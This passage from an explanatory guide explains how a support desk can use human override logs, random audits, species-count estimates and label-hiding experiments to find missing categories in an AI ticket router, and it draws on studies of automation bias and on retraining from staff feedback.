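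The word list did nearly as well as the classifier, which needed a person to label ten comments per rule. The hospital group adopted neither as a filter. The comments averaged 25 characters, so staff could read all of them. Staff now receive each day's comments by email with the cranky ones highlighted. A support desk with 2,000 overrides a month, or about 67 a day, could do the same. But it shouldn't rely on anger alone, because an agent who is used to working around a missing category may write a calm note.

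Comment frequency may do badly partly because people use the comment field for other things. *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) describes two US health systems whose staff reviewed comments daily and received 623,270 override comments between January 2019 and June 2022. The researchers sorted a random sample of 100 override comments and 100 messages from a separate feedback link. About 22% of the sample explained a clinical exception, such as "Patient discharging today", and another 10% accepted the alert or supplied the information it requested.

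A single comment can still be enough if somebody checks it. One doctor wrote that a patient had "already received beta blocker", and the reviewers found that this alert's drug list also omitted carvedilol. Adding it cut the alert's frequency by 97%. In another case, a doctor at a small hospital complained about an alert that asked for each patient's primary team. The hospital didn't assign patients to teams, so Rubins and colleagues turned the alert off there.

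Counting overrides shows where they are concentrated, but not why staff make them. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, ranked about 1,500 alerts at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital system, by how often staff overrode them from January to June 2023. Eleven alerts produced nearly half of all overrides. A panel of more than 30 specialists then discussed why. For four of the eight alerts with steady override numbers, the panel's main explanation was that regulations required the alerts, so the hospital couldn't simply remove them.

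Overrides of the other three alerts had risen sharply. One of these alerts warned that a patient's isolation precautions didn't match an infection, and its overrides jumped in April 2023, mostly at one site. Technical staff found no error in the alert's logic. Interviews showed that the hospital had just ended universal masking and that bedside nurses, many of them new, thought the task belonged to infection control administrators. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended showing the alert only to those administrators. They don't report whether overrides fell afterwards.

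At a support desk, ranking clusters of overrides by count would show the largest sources of extra work, and charting weekly counts by team would show sudden changes. Rare missing categories would rank near the bottom, so staff also have to read the smaller clusters, starting with those whose comments describe something the labels can't express.

### Searching for cases that nobody overrode

The expert has 30 of the month's 600 closed-account refunds, and the desk wants the rest. The desk can average the 30 messages' vectors and rank all 100,000 requests by their similarity to that average. The search can use only the customers' messages, because requests without an override have no reason field and many have no useful resolution, so many ordinary refund questions will also rank highly. An LLM can check the top few thousand requests against the written definition, and the expert can read those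 it accepts.

A search of messages won't find a customer who wrote only "Where is my refund?". The desk can find her by searching the payments records for refunds that banks returned because the account was closed. Suppose the two searches together find 510 of the 600, including all 120 that support agents overrode. The desk now has 390 examples that nobody corrected, many of them written by customers who never got past the automatic reply.

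This approach needs examples to start from, but Lakkaraju and colleagues designed a search for confident errors that doesn't. It covers every item that a model has given one particular label with confidence above a threshold, which was 0.65 in their experiments. At the invented desk, that could be every request confidently labelled "refund status".

The software first divides these items into groups with short descriptions. It starts with combinations of features that often occur together, such as messages that contain both "refund" and "closed". It then repeatedly picks the description that covers the most remaining items relative to its penalty, until every item belongs to a group. The penalty is lower if a group's items have similar features and confidence scores, if they differ from those in other groups, and if the description is short.

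Next, a reviewer checks one item from each group. After that, an algorithm chooses which group to sample from each time. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler has to balance playing the machine that has paid best against trying machines that she has hardly played. In simplified form, the algorithm picks the group with the highest value of

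$$\bar u_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{N_i}}$$

where $\bar u_i$ is the average reward from group $i$ so far, $N_i$ is the number of reviews in that group and $N$ is the number of reviews overall. A confident error earns a reward of 1, minus a small charge for the reviewer's time.

Suppose a reviewer has found six errors in ten requests from group A, none in ten from group B and none in two from group C. Without the time penalty, the values for A, B and C are 1.39, 0.79 and 1.76. The algorithm picks C because two reviews are too few to estimate its error rate well. If the next two requests from C are also correct, the algorithm switches to A. The full version gives older results less weight as a group shrinks, because the reviewer may already have removed most of the group's errors.

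Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the search on film comments, subjective and objective sentences, Amazon reviews, and photos of cats and dogs. The algorithm reviewed 20% of the confident items. The partition concentrated the errors in fewer groups than random groups of the same sizes did, with 32% to 37% lower entropy (a measure of how evenly the errors are spread). The full search also had less cumulative regret than random sampling, checking the least confident items, or looking for items unlike the training data. Regret is the reward lost compared with always choosing the best group, so it doesn't measure the share of errors the search found.

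The search assumes that confident errors cluster and that the available features can distinguish those clusters. Lakkaraju and colleagues largely built the first assumption into three of their four tests by removing whole subgroups from the training data. In the photo test, for example, all the dogs in the training data were black, so the model classified white dogs as cats. The Amazon test is more natural because the researchers trained the model on electronics reviews and then used it on book reviews. Attenberg and colleagues found that a new model could learn from the errors people had identified, which also supports the first assumption. But nobody has shown that errors at a support desk cluster this neatly.

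The second assumption would fail for customers who write only "Where is my refund?", unless the desk adds the payment record to the features. The reward is also the same for the fiftieth closed-account refund as for the first example of an unknown type, so the algorithm could use most of its reviews on a category the expert already knows. Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest an extension that reduces the reward once the search has found enough errors of one type, and a desk looking for missing categories would need this extension.

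### When to create a category

A cluster is worth its own category if its requests need different handling, arrive often enough, are recognisable to staff and are likely to continue. The prompt for sorting support tickets in *RAILS* (2026) gives a useful standard for how broad a category should be. A support agent should be able to tell from the label alone what the problem concerns and what to do about it, but one label should still cover every ticket that shares a cause or asks for the same thing. By that standard, "refund problem" is too broad, and separate labels for each bank would be too narrow.

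The desk should measure volume in requests, not overrides. Suppose it takes 30 hours to write, test and maintain a new label for six months, and each correctly routed request saves six minutes of work. The label must then route 300 requests correctly, or 50 a month, to save as much time as it takes. The threshold should be somewhat higher, since a longer list of labels can make the router less accurate on other requests, as Gillespie and Perry's tests suggest.

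To test whether staff can recognise the category, the desk can give two support agents the category's definition and 40 requests, half that belong in it and half that only look similar. If the agents often disagree, the router will probably make mistakes too. For the last test, the desk can look at earlier months and ask what causes the requests. If the cause is a fault that somebody is about to fix, the requests need a temporary rule with an end date rather than a new category.

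| Type (invented) | Cases in the sample | Requests found in the month | Result of the tests | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund to a closed account | 30 | 510 | Passes all four | Create a category |
| Parcel-locker code doesn't work | 34 | 700 | Courier will fix the fault next month | Add a temporary rule |
| Compensation needing a manager's approval | 20 | 180 | Two agents agreed on only 24 of 40 requests | Rewrite the definition and test again |
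| Product gave an electric shock | 2 | 9 | Too few for the volume test | Send to the safety team anyway |

The largest cluster doesn't become a category, and one of the smallest gets its own rule. Cluster size is a reasonable test when a mistake causes a few minutes' delay, but a bad one when someone could get hurt.

### How many types remain unfound

The expert can also use her sample to estimate how many types of "no category fits" override she hasn't seen. Ecologists have the same problem when they count species in a forest. Species that turn up only once in a sample are evidence that the sample missed others.

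The Good–Turing estimate, named after the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next case will be a new type. If $n$ is the number of cases and $f_1$ the number of types seen exactly once, the estimate is

$$\frac{f_1}{n}=\frac{8}{100}=8\%$$

We can see why this works by setting aside each of the 100 cases in turn and checking whether the other 99 include one of the same type. Eight cases are the only ones of their type, so 8% of the cases would have been new to someone who had seen all the others. The estimate is rough with only 100 cases, and an approximate 95% interval runs from almost zero to 16%.

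The whole log has about 400 "no category fits" overrides, so about 300 are still unread. At 8%, about 24 of those belong to types the expert hasn't seen.

The Chao1 estimate gives a lower bound for the total number of types. It also uses $f_2$, the number of types seen exactly twice, and $S$, the number of types seen so far:

$$S+\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}=15+\frac{8^2}{2\times 4}=23$$

The formula comes from a model in which each type $i$ turns up in the sample $\lambda_i$ times on average, with the actual count varying at random. The expected numbers of types seen zero times, once and twice are then

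$$F_0=\sum_i e^{-\lambda_i},\qquad F_1=\sum_i \lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i},\qquad F_2=\sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_i^2 e^{-\lambda_i}$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that $F_1^2$ can't exceed $2F_0F_2$, so the number of unseen types $F_0$ is at least $F_1^2/(2F_2)$. The true number equals this bound only if all types are equally common, and is higher otherwise. The expert has to use her observed counts in place of the expected ones, so 23 is an estimate of the lower bound and could be too high. A standard 95% interval runs from about 17 to 53.

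If eight unseen types account for 24 of the unread overrides, they average three each. Few of these types are likely to justify a new category, but the electric-shock reports show why someone should still read the overrides.

Both estimates assume that the expert drew her cases at random and independently, and that the mix of types stays the same. A product launch next month could introduce a type that no calculation from this month's log would predict. The estimates also assume that she sorted the cases correctly, and mistakes among the rarest types can change the results considerably. Suppose a colleague points out that four of the eight single cases are really two pairs. That leaves 13 types, four occurring once and six twice. The Good–Turing estimate falls to 4%, and Chao1 falls from 23 to about 14. A second reviewer should check every type that appears only once or twice before the desk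 uses either number.

The estimates cover only request types for which support agents override the router's label and the review marks "no category fits". A type that the assistant always answers on its own, or whose label agents always accept, could arrive 1,000 times a month without changing the 8% or the 23.

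## Measuring what the override log leaves out

The invented desk's override log contains 120 of the month's 600 closed-account refunds. The assistant answered most of the other 480 without a support agent seeing them. Agents saw the rest and accepted the router's label. Some of these customers then gave up, leaving no later record that the answer was wrong.

### Unseen requests and customers who give up

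When the assistant answers a request alone, a support agent sees it only if the customer writes back. If more customers give up, agents have fewer chances to override, and the log gets shorter even though the service has got worse.

Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers*, studied customers who leave a chat queue without closing the app. If a customer typed a question while waiting and nothing afterwards, the timestamps can't show whether she left before the reply or read it and had nothing to add. Such conversations made up 3% to 70% of the total at 17 companies, and 22% on average. These figures are upper bounds on silent abandonment, because some of the customers did get help. At one US telecommunications company, the researchers used the text of the conversations to separate the two groups and estimated that 12.6% of all conversations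 were silent abandonments. To the researchers' knowledge, companies count all such customers as served, which inflates the companies' quality figures.

Those customers left before a person replied, so the percentages don't show how many people give up after a wrong automatic answer. Silence is just as hard to interpret at the invented desk, where only the payments record shows whether a customer gave up or received their money.

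People who give up on one attempt may also try again, which inflates the number of requests. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) describes call centres for SNAP, the US food assistance programme, where an average of 54.5% of callers abandon the queue. These callers are very likely to call back, because new applicants can't enrol without an interview. A support desk should link repeated messages about the same problem before counting them. It should also wait a couple of weeks before sampling a month's unseen decisions, to give customers time to write back.

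Some customers leave before they describe their problem, so a review of requests will miss them. Castellanos and colleagues cite an estimate that 17% of customers abandoned an automated phone menu.

### How often people accept wrong answers

Automation bias varies with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Its measured strength varies widely across the recent experiments.

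*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All of them had taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output. Half the doctors received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on doctors who read the bad advice was probably larger.

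Experience gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study of 27 radiologists reading mammograms. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI suggested the right rating, but only 19.8% when it suggested a wrong one. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The review warns against applying these figures directly to practice because the AI was simulated and 12 of its last 40 suggestions were wrong.

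Other experiments found much smaller effects. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the US public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials and West Point cadets in 3.9%. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether the percentage of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%, then saw an AI's estimate. They switched to the AI's side of that threshold in 67 of 560 assessments, and 38 of those switches replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Those 38 are about 7% of all assessments, but the rate was higher among the assessments where the AI was wrong.

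The choice of participants may explain part of this disagreement. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Evidence of the bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did tasks that resembled their real work. This is mildly encouraging for support desks, although the radiologists were also experts doing a familiar task.

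The closest evidence comes from Alibaba's customer service. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that support agents followed the AI's suggestion in 22.8% of cases when it matched the customer's identified issue and in 19.1% when it didn't, so a mismatch made little difference. The weakest fifth of agents followed 40.4% of matching suggestions and 37.0% of the others. Agents took six to eight seconds on average to decide. Following a suggestion during a chat differs from accepting a router's category, so a router's acceptance rate could be quite different.

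Missing categories may be especially easy to overlook. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The workers caught 82% of mistyped figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or type of emission, but only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the task's rules to spot. Similarly, a support agent has to know what "refund status" covers before she can see that a closed-account refund doesn't belong there.

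Warnings about particular cases might help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors evaluated cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it containing deliberate errors. Some also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light that combined ratings from three other LLMs. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other doctors, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 13.9. At the invented desk, though, three other LLMs might all rate "refund status" as a good fit for a closed-account refund. The light would then be green, and agents might check the label less carefully.

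### Pressures against overriding

An override can require extra work, such as choosing a new label, writing a line of explanation and transferring the request. Beck and colleagues tested the effect of extra work by requiring half of their participants to enter the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. Those participants made fewer corrections and accepted more errors, but they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse. A small bonus for the most accurate participants had no meaningful effect. A support desk that asks for a line of explanation may therefore lose a few genuine overrides but also prevent some careless ones.

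A heavy workload adds to the problem. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure didn't change how often wrong advice overturned a correct judgment, but the resulting errors were larger. None of these experiments tested handling-time targets, but such targets plausibly discourage overrides because the extra time counts against the agent. Suppose the invented desk allows six minutes per request and an override adds 90 seconds. The agent spends a quarter of her allowance correcting the router, while someone else is credited with the time she saves the payments team. The desk can avoid this by excluding override time from her average handling time.

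Requiring approval can discourage overrides because agents have to wait and may have to argue with a supervisor. The Allegheny hotline staff still sometimes overrode wrong scores when they needed a supervisor's approval, but a child's safety is a much stronger reason to seek approval than a mislabelled refund. A support desk can limit approvals to actions such as paying out money and let agents change labels freely.

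The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), makes similar recommendations for AI decisions about people. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) says reviewers need the authority to override and the confidence that nobody will penalise them for it. ICO's *Human review* adds that organisations should give reviewers a manageable caseload and enough time for each task. Most support routing has lower stakes than the decisions this guidance is meant for, but an override log depends on the same conditions.

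### Reading a low override rate

A low override rate can mean that the router is rarely wrong or that staff rarely correct it. If the router is wrong in a share $e$ of the decisions agents see, and agents override a share $c$ of those wrong decisions, then justified overrides make up

$$r = e \times c$$

of the decisions they see. The log shows only $r$. At the invented desk, reviewers found that the router was wrong in 74% of the sampled overrides, so about 1,480 of the 2,000 were justified, or 3.7% of the 40,000 decisions that agents saw. The router could be wrong 4.6% of the time with agents catching 80% of its errors, or wrong 18.5% of the time with agents catching 20%.

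The expert can tell these possibilities apart by reviewing accepted decisions. In a random sample of 950, the expert would expect to find about 9 wrong decisions in the first case and 148 in the second.

Regulators treat routine agreement as a warning sign. ADGM, Abu Dhabi's international financial centre, recommends monitoring how often reviewers accept an AI's output and why, and flagging those who routinely agree with it. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a manager who clicks to reject a job applicant because of a low automated score may not be meaningfully involved. An agent who accepts every label may be right every time, so a flag should lead to a check of her decisions rather than a reprimand. Her speed won't show whether those decisions are correct. Participants in Beck and colleagues' study spent an average of 55 seconds on the figures they judged correctly and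 55 on those they got wrong.

### A weighted random audit

Medicine has a similar problem called partial verification. When researchers evaluate a screening test, only some of the patients may also get the definitive test for the disease. In *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, Arifin and Yusof (2025) explain that this selective checking biases estimates of the screening test's accuracy. Overrides are also a selective check. Closed-account refunds make up 6% of the override log, so if the expert assumed that all 100,000 requests resembled the log, she would estimate 6,000 such refunds instead of 600.

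One correction weights each verified case so that it also represents similar cases nobody verified. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives an example in which 109 of 111 patients with the same pair of test results were verified. A count of 8 in that group becomes 8 × 111/109, or about 8.15. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a related method, which uses the proportion of verified patients who have the disease to estimate how many of the rest have it.

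Both methods work only if the verified patients in each group resemble the unverified ones. The two can easily differ if doctors choose whom to verify for reasons missing from the data. A support desk can avoid this problem by sampling at random within each group.

Suppose the expert reviews random samples of the overridden, accepted and unseen decisions. She uses the blind form described earlier and checks the payments record in every refund case.

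| Group (invented) | Requests | Reviewed | Closed-account refunds found | Weight | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overridden | 2,000 | 500 | 30 | 4 | 120 |
| Accepted | 38,000 | 950 | 2 | 40 | 80 |
| Unseen | 60,000 | 1,500 | 10 | 40 | 400 |
| All | 100,000 | 2,950 | 42 | | 600 |

The weight is the size of the group divided by the number reviewed. Each refund in the unseen sample stands for 40, so ten of them represent about 400. Agents saw an estimated 200 more and overrode 120 of those, or about 60%. The log therefore held about a fifth of the estimated 600 refunds.

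The audit can also estimate how many customers gave up. If seven of the ten refunds in the unseen sample are still unpaid a month later, about 280 customers would have an unpaid refund with no override or follow-up message to reveal it.

### How uncertain the estimate is

Another random sample would produce different counts. If the expert finds $x$ cases in a group and they make up a share $p$ of her sample, the variance of that count is about $x(1-p)$. Multiplying the count by its weight $w$ multiplies the variance by $w^2$. Reviewing a fraction $f$ of the group leaves less of it unknown, which reduces the variance by a factor of $1-f$. Adding the three groups gives

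$$V=\sum w^2\,x\,(1-p)(1-f)$$

The overridden group contributes about 340 to the variance, the accepted group 3,110 and the unseen group 15,500, for a total of about 18,950. The standard error is the square root of that total, about 138. Since 1.96 × 138 is about 270, the rough 95% interval is 600 ± 270, or 330 to 870. The log's share of the cases could therefore be from 14% to 36%.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the ten unseen cases, where a single mistake by the expert would change the total by 40. The estimate for accepted decisions is even less reliable on its own because it is based on only two cases. A more exact method for such small counts gives a range of about 10 to 290 for the group, so agents might have caught anywhere from 29% to 92% of the refunds they saw. Even if the expert had found none among the 950, there could still have been about 120 in the group. Halving the width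 of the overall interval would take roughly four times as many reviews.

The desk can improve its estimate by using the requests it has already found. The earlier searches found 510 closed-account refunds, including all 120 overrides, so the true total can't be as low as 330. If those searches had found ten of the twelve refunds in the accepted and unseen samples, the two they missed would represent about 80 more, giving an estimated total of about 590 and an interval of roughly 520 to 800.

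The same reviews can reveal types of request that never appear in the log. If a type occurs 120 times a month among the unseen decisions, the expert should find about three examples in her sample of 1,500, and she has a 95% chance of finding at least one. She would probably miss a type that occurs only ten times a month.

### Hiding the router's choice

An audit can show which wrong decisions agents accepted, but not whether the router's label influenced the agents. A support desk can test this by hiding the label on a random share of requests. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that people rely less on an AI's wrong answers if they have to decide before seeing its recommendation.

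Suppose the invented desk hides the router's label on 4,000 of the 40,000 requests that agents see. The router still chooses a category and the software stores it, but the agent starts with an empty field. She can choose any category or press "no category fits". Agents disagree with the router on 9% of these requests, compared with 5% of the 36,000 where they see its label, a difference of 4 percentage points (95% interval about 3.1 to 4.9).

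Automation bias doesn't account for all of that difference, because agents without a label to start from will sometimes choose another acceptable category or make a mistake that the router would have prevented. Blind reviewers therefore need to check a sample of the disagreements from both groups. Suppose they find that the router was wrong in 60% of the disagreements with the label hidden and 74% with it shown. Agents would then have caught errors on 5.4% of requests with the label hidden and 3.7% with it shown. Across the 40,000 requests a month, agents would catch about 680 fewer errors with the label shown. The test would include only about 20 closed-account refunds with a hidden label, too few to measure the effect on that category alone.

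The experiment may also find no effect. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier randomised trial in which giving judges a pretrial risk assessment had little overall effect on their decisions. Agents will notice the empty field and may take more care than usual, which would exaggerate the difference.

In a variation, the agent chooses a category, then sees the router's label and decides whether to change her answer. The desk gets two answers to the same request and can count helpful and harmful switches, as *Stuck on Suggestions* did. Good advice can still help when it comes second. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI provided a first opinion or a second one. Answering twice takes longer, so the desk would probably use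 this method for only a small share of requests.

### Varying which model's answer agents see

Another way to measure a label's influence is to change which label agents see. Deliberately showing a bad label could harm the customer, but a desk with two similarly accurate routers can choose at random which router's label to show.

Lee and colleagues used this approach in the 2022 admissions cycle of a highly selective US university. They built two models of the same design that predicted an applicant's chance of admission from the application, one trained on a single earlier admissions cycle and the other on two. Each model scored applicants from 1 to 10. For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers randomly chose which model's score to show admissions officers, who didn't know which model had produced it. The two models gave different scores to 14,305 applicants (73.2%).

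The researchers wanted to know how much a more favourable score changed the decision on the same applicant, which they called algorithmic sensitivity:

$$AS = E[Y(H)-Y(L)]$$

Here $Y(H)$ is 1 if the university would admit the applicant after officers saw the higher score and 0 if it wouldn't. $Y(L)$ is the same for the lower score, and $E$ is the average over applicants with different scores. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one person, but random assignment makes the two groups comparable.

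Showing the higher score raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.21). Larger gaps between the two scores didn't produce consistently larger effects. Lee and colleagues conclude that the results rule out effects above roughly one percentage point. But only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so a one-point effect would still change the admission rate by about a quarter.

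Officers may have paid little attention to the score, or they may have used it but ignored modest differences. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Officers also read essays and recommendation letters, and the university presented the score as a rough guide rather than a recommendation. A support agent who sees a prefilled label and decides in a few seconds could be much more sensitive to the label.

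Suppose the invented desk has two routers, A and B, that disagree on 4,000 of the requests agents see. The desk shows agents A's label on half of these requests and B's label on the other half. If agents end up with A's category 70% of the time when they see A's label and 25% of the time when they see B's, the label shown determines the result in about 45% of these cases. If the two percentages were equal, the label would have no average effect.

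The experiment can't measure anything on requests where the two routers agree. If both lack a category for closed-account refunds and both choose "refund status", agents see the same label either way. Hiding the label is the better test for a missing category.

### Dividing the reviews

A desk has to divide its reviews between finding new categories and estimating how common they are. For the narrowest interval around a total, the number of reviews in each group should be proportional to

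$$N\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

where $N$ is the size of the group and $p$ the share of it that belongs to the category. With the audit's 2,950 reviews, this gives about 200 overrides, 720 accepted decisions and 2,030 unseen ones. The interval would narrow only slightly, from about ±270 to ±250, while the expert would read 300 fewer overrides and find about 18 fewer examples of closed-account refunds there. The original division is therefore a reasonable compromise for a desk that is still looking for new categories.

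Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, offer a more general rule for directing human attention. They studied peer review, with an LLM scoring ten aspects of each research paper and a human assessing only some of them. In their simplest model, the value of asking a person about one aspect is

$$\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(H_\perp)$$

where $H_\perp$ is the part of the person's judgment that the AI's scores can't predict, and $\beta$ measures how strongly that part predicts the paper's final score. Asking about three aspects gave predictions almost as accurate as asking about all ten. Choosing aspects by importance alone, or by how much people and the AI disagreed, did substantially worse. The human judgments came from an LLM's reading of existing reviews, so the results are probably optimistic, and selecting aspects of a paper differs from selecting support requests.

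The rule suggests that a desk shouldn't send all its reviews to the categories with the most overrides. If agents always change "payment problem" to "invoice correction" for the same obvious reason, the desk will learn very little from another 100 reviews. Reviews are more useful where agents' choices are hard to predict and a mistake has serious consequences for the customer.

An audit of 2,950 requests is a lot of work, about 98 hours at two minutes each, so the invented desk might do one only every few months. In other months, its expert could divide her usual 500 reviews like this:

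| Source (invented desk) | Reviews | Expected refunds, first case | Expected refunds, reversed case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override log | 200 | 12 | 2 |
| Low-confidence requests | 100 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Random requests that nobody overrode | 200 | 1 | 1.2 |

The two cases come from the earlier comparison of 500 reviews. The router gives most closed-account refunds a high score in one case and a low score in the other. None of these studies tested a split between low-confidence and random reviews, so this one is only a starting point. If the low-confidence reviews keep showing the same confusion between two known labels, the desk can use some of those reviews elsewhere. If the random reviews turn up types that aren't in the log, the desk should review more random requests.

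When the desk estimates totals, it must keep the low-confidence reviews out of the random sample or weight them separately. Otherwise, low-confidence requests will count too heavily. If the router and the mix of requests haven't changed much, the desk can combine the random reviews from several months, which would give it 1,200 after half a year.

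## Changing the router and testing the change

The hypothetical support desk now knows that about 600 customers a month write about refunds to closed accounts, and it has found 510 of their requests. It still has to decide what to change. Adding a label might fix this problem, but other problems in the log need simpler fixes, and some have nothing to do with the router.

### Matching the repair to the fault

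*Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes NVInfo, an assistant that answers questions from NVIDIA's 30,000 employees. A router sends each question to one of seven specialised components, which cover subjects such as company policies, regional holidays and the cafeteria menu. In the first three months after release, employees gave 495 answers a thumbs-down. The researchers traced only 26 of these (5.25%) to the router, so a perfect router would not have resolved the other 469 complaints. In one routing error, an employee asked how many vacation days NVIDIA Canada has, and the router chose the holiday calendar instead of company policies.

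Routing faults make up a much larger share of a support desk's override log, because many overrides change the router's label. The desk can still choose from several ways to fix them.

A written rule is the quickest fix if a reliable fact identifies the cases. The invented desk could send a refund question to the payments team whenever the payment record shows that the bank returned the money because the account was closed. The rule would work even for a customer who writes only "Where is my refund?", but it would miss customers who write before the bank has returned the money.

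A new help article is enough if the category is right and the assistant only lacks information. For closed accounts, an article would let the assistant explain the problem, but somebody would still have to check the new bank details and reissue the refund.

If an LLM router confuses two labels that are already on its list, the desk can rewrite their descriptions. For example, it could add a note to the description of "change delivery address" that the label doesn't cover cancellations.

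The desk has decided that closed-account refunds need a new label. If the router is an LLM, the desk adds the label and its definition to the prompt. It should also narrow the description of "refund status" so that closed-account refunds don't seem to fit both labels. If the router is a trained classifier, the desk needs to retrain it with examples of the new label. The desk could combine the label with the payment-record rule, but the calculations below cover only the label.

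Even a small change to a prompt can affect decisions about other categories. Some specialists at ByteDance wanted to define their own ticket types for the company's escalation system. Liu and colleagues warn that varied prompts could make the LLM's performance unstable, and suggest testing on past tickets after such changes.

### Why overrides alone distort a router

Closed-account refunds make up 6% of the override log but only 0.6% of all requests. If the desk trains a classifier on the log alone, the classifier will learn to expect them far too often. Bayes' theorem shows the size of the effect:

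$$\frac{P(m\mid x)}{1-P(m\mid x)}=\frac{P(x\mid m)}{P(x\mid \text{not } m)}\times\frac{P(m)}{1-P(m)}$$

Here $x$ is the message and $m$ means that it belongs to the missing category. The left side is the odds that the message is a closed-account refund. The first factor on the right measures how much more likely the wording is in closed-account refunds than in other requests, and the second measures how common the category is.

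The second factor is 0.06/0.94 in the log and 0.006/0.994 among all requests, so training on the log multiplies the odds by about 10.6. A message with a 10% chance of being a closed-account refund has odds of 1 to 9. The classifier would put the odds at about 1.17 to 1, or a probability of 54%, so it would choose the new label and be wrong about nine such messages in ten.

The calculation assumes that the log distorts only how common the category is, but the other requests in the log are unrepresentative too. Support agents have little reason to override "refund status" when it is right, so the log contains few ordinary refund questions, which the classifier most needs to distinguish from closed-account refunds.

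The desk can correct the balance by adding randomly chosen requests and weighting each example by the number of requests it represents. Training then minimises the weighted average error

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the classifier's error on example $i$ and $w_i$ is that example's weight. The desk's earlier audit supplies 2,908 requests from outside the category. With their audit weights of 4 or 40, they represent 99,400 requests. Each of the 510 known closed-account refunds gets a weight of 600/510, or about 1.18, so together they represent 600. The category now has 0.6% of the total weight, as it should.

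With these weights, a single mislabelled request can count 40 times and badly skew the result, so a second reviewer should check the labels. The weighting also uses the 510 known refunds to represent the 90 that the desk's searches missed, which may be worded differently.

A desk that changes its LLM router only through the prompt doesn't need training weights, but it still needs a representative set of requests for testing. Without one, it will misjudge how often the router gives the new label to requests that belong under another label.

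### Filtering and keeping old examples

In the Airbnb pilot, where support agents annotated an assistant's draft replies during their normal work, Zhao and colleagues measured the effects of filtering the annotations and keeping old data. They didn't test weights of this kind, which they list as future work.

One measure, recall at 75, is the share of relevant documents that appear among the first 75 results from a collection of about 10,000. The original models scored 0.634. Training on annotations that Airbnb collected outside live support raised the score to 0.670, and training on the support agents' annotations raised it to 0.708. The new process also shortened the time between model updates from three months to weeks.

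Filtering seems to account for much of the advantage. Before the search models were trained, an LLM removed 14.3% of the examples, such as those where the annotation conflicted with the agent's reply. Without this step, recall was 0.670, no better than with the older annotations. But a filter can be too strict. The model that retrieved documents did best when its training data included some annotations that reviewers had disputed, while the model that ranked those documents did best with only undisputed ones.

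Mixing old and new annotations worked better than using only new ones. It raised precision at 8, the share of the top eight documents that were relevant, by 8% on older data and 4% on recent data. A support desk has another reason to keep old examples. Once the router handles most closed-account refunds correctly, agents will stop overriding them, and they will almost disappear from new logs. If the desk then retrains only on recent overrides, the router may start misrouting these refunds again.

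Zhao and colleagues tested the models on the most recent tenth of the data, which is a better check than a random split. But the test annotations came from the same pilot as the training annotations, so the models may have improved partly by learning these agents' annotation habits. The scores are also for document search rather than routing, so the invented desk can't expect gains of the same size.

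### Two attempts to train on feedback

Liu and colleagues trained ByteDance's escalation system on specialists' votes for and against escalations. If a specialist approved, the team used the LLM's answer and reasoning as a training example. If a specialist disapproved, the team gave the LLM the corrected category and had it write new reasoning to match. They trained on votes from August to October 2024 and 148 tickets that people had labelled before launch, then tested on 160 tickets from November and December.

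Training raised recall, the share of tickets needing escalation that the system escalated, from 82.1% to 91.2%. Precision, the share of escalations that were justified, stayed at about 82%. Training on the labels without the reasoning gave a recall of only 84.1%. This is another reason for a desk to record why an agent overrode the router as well as which label she chose.

But the votes cover only escalated tickets, so the test leaves out serious tickets that the system missed, and the true recall is probably lower than 91.2%. If the test tickets had the same 81% share of favourable votes as the whole period, escalating all 160 would have given almost the same precision as the system achieved, with perfect recall. The votes seem to have helped the system catch more of the kinds of ticket it already escalated, but the test gives little evidence that the system got better at deciding which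 tickets not to escalate.

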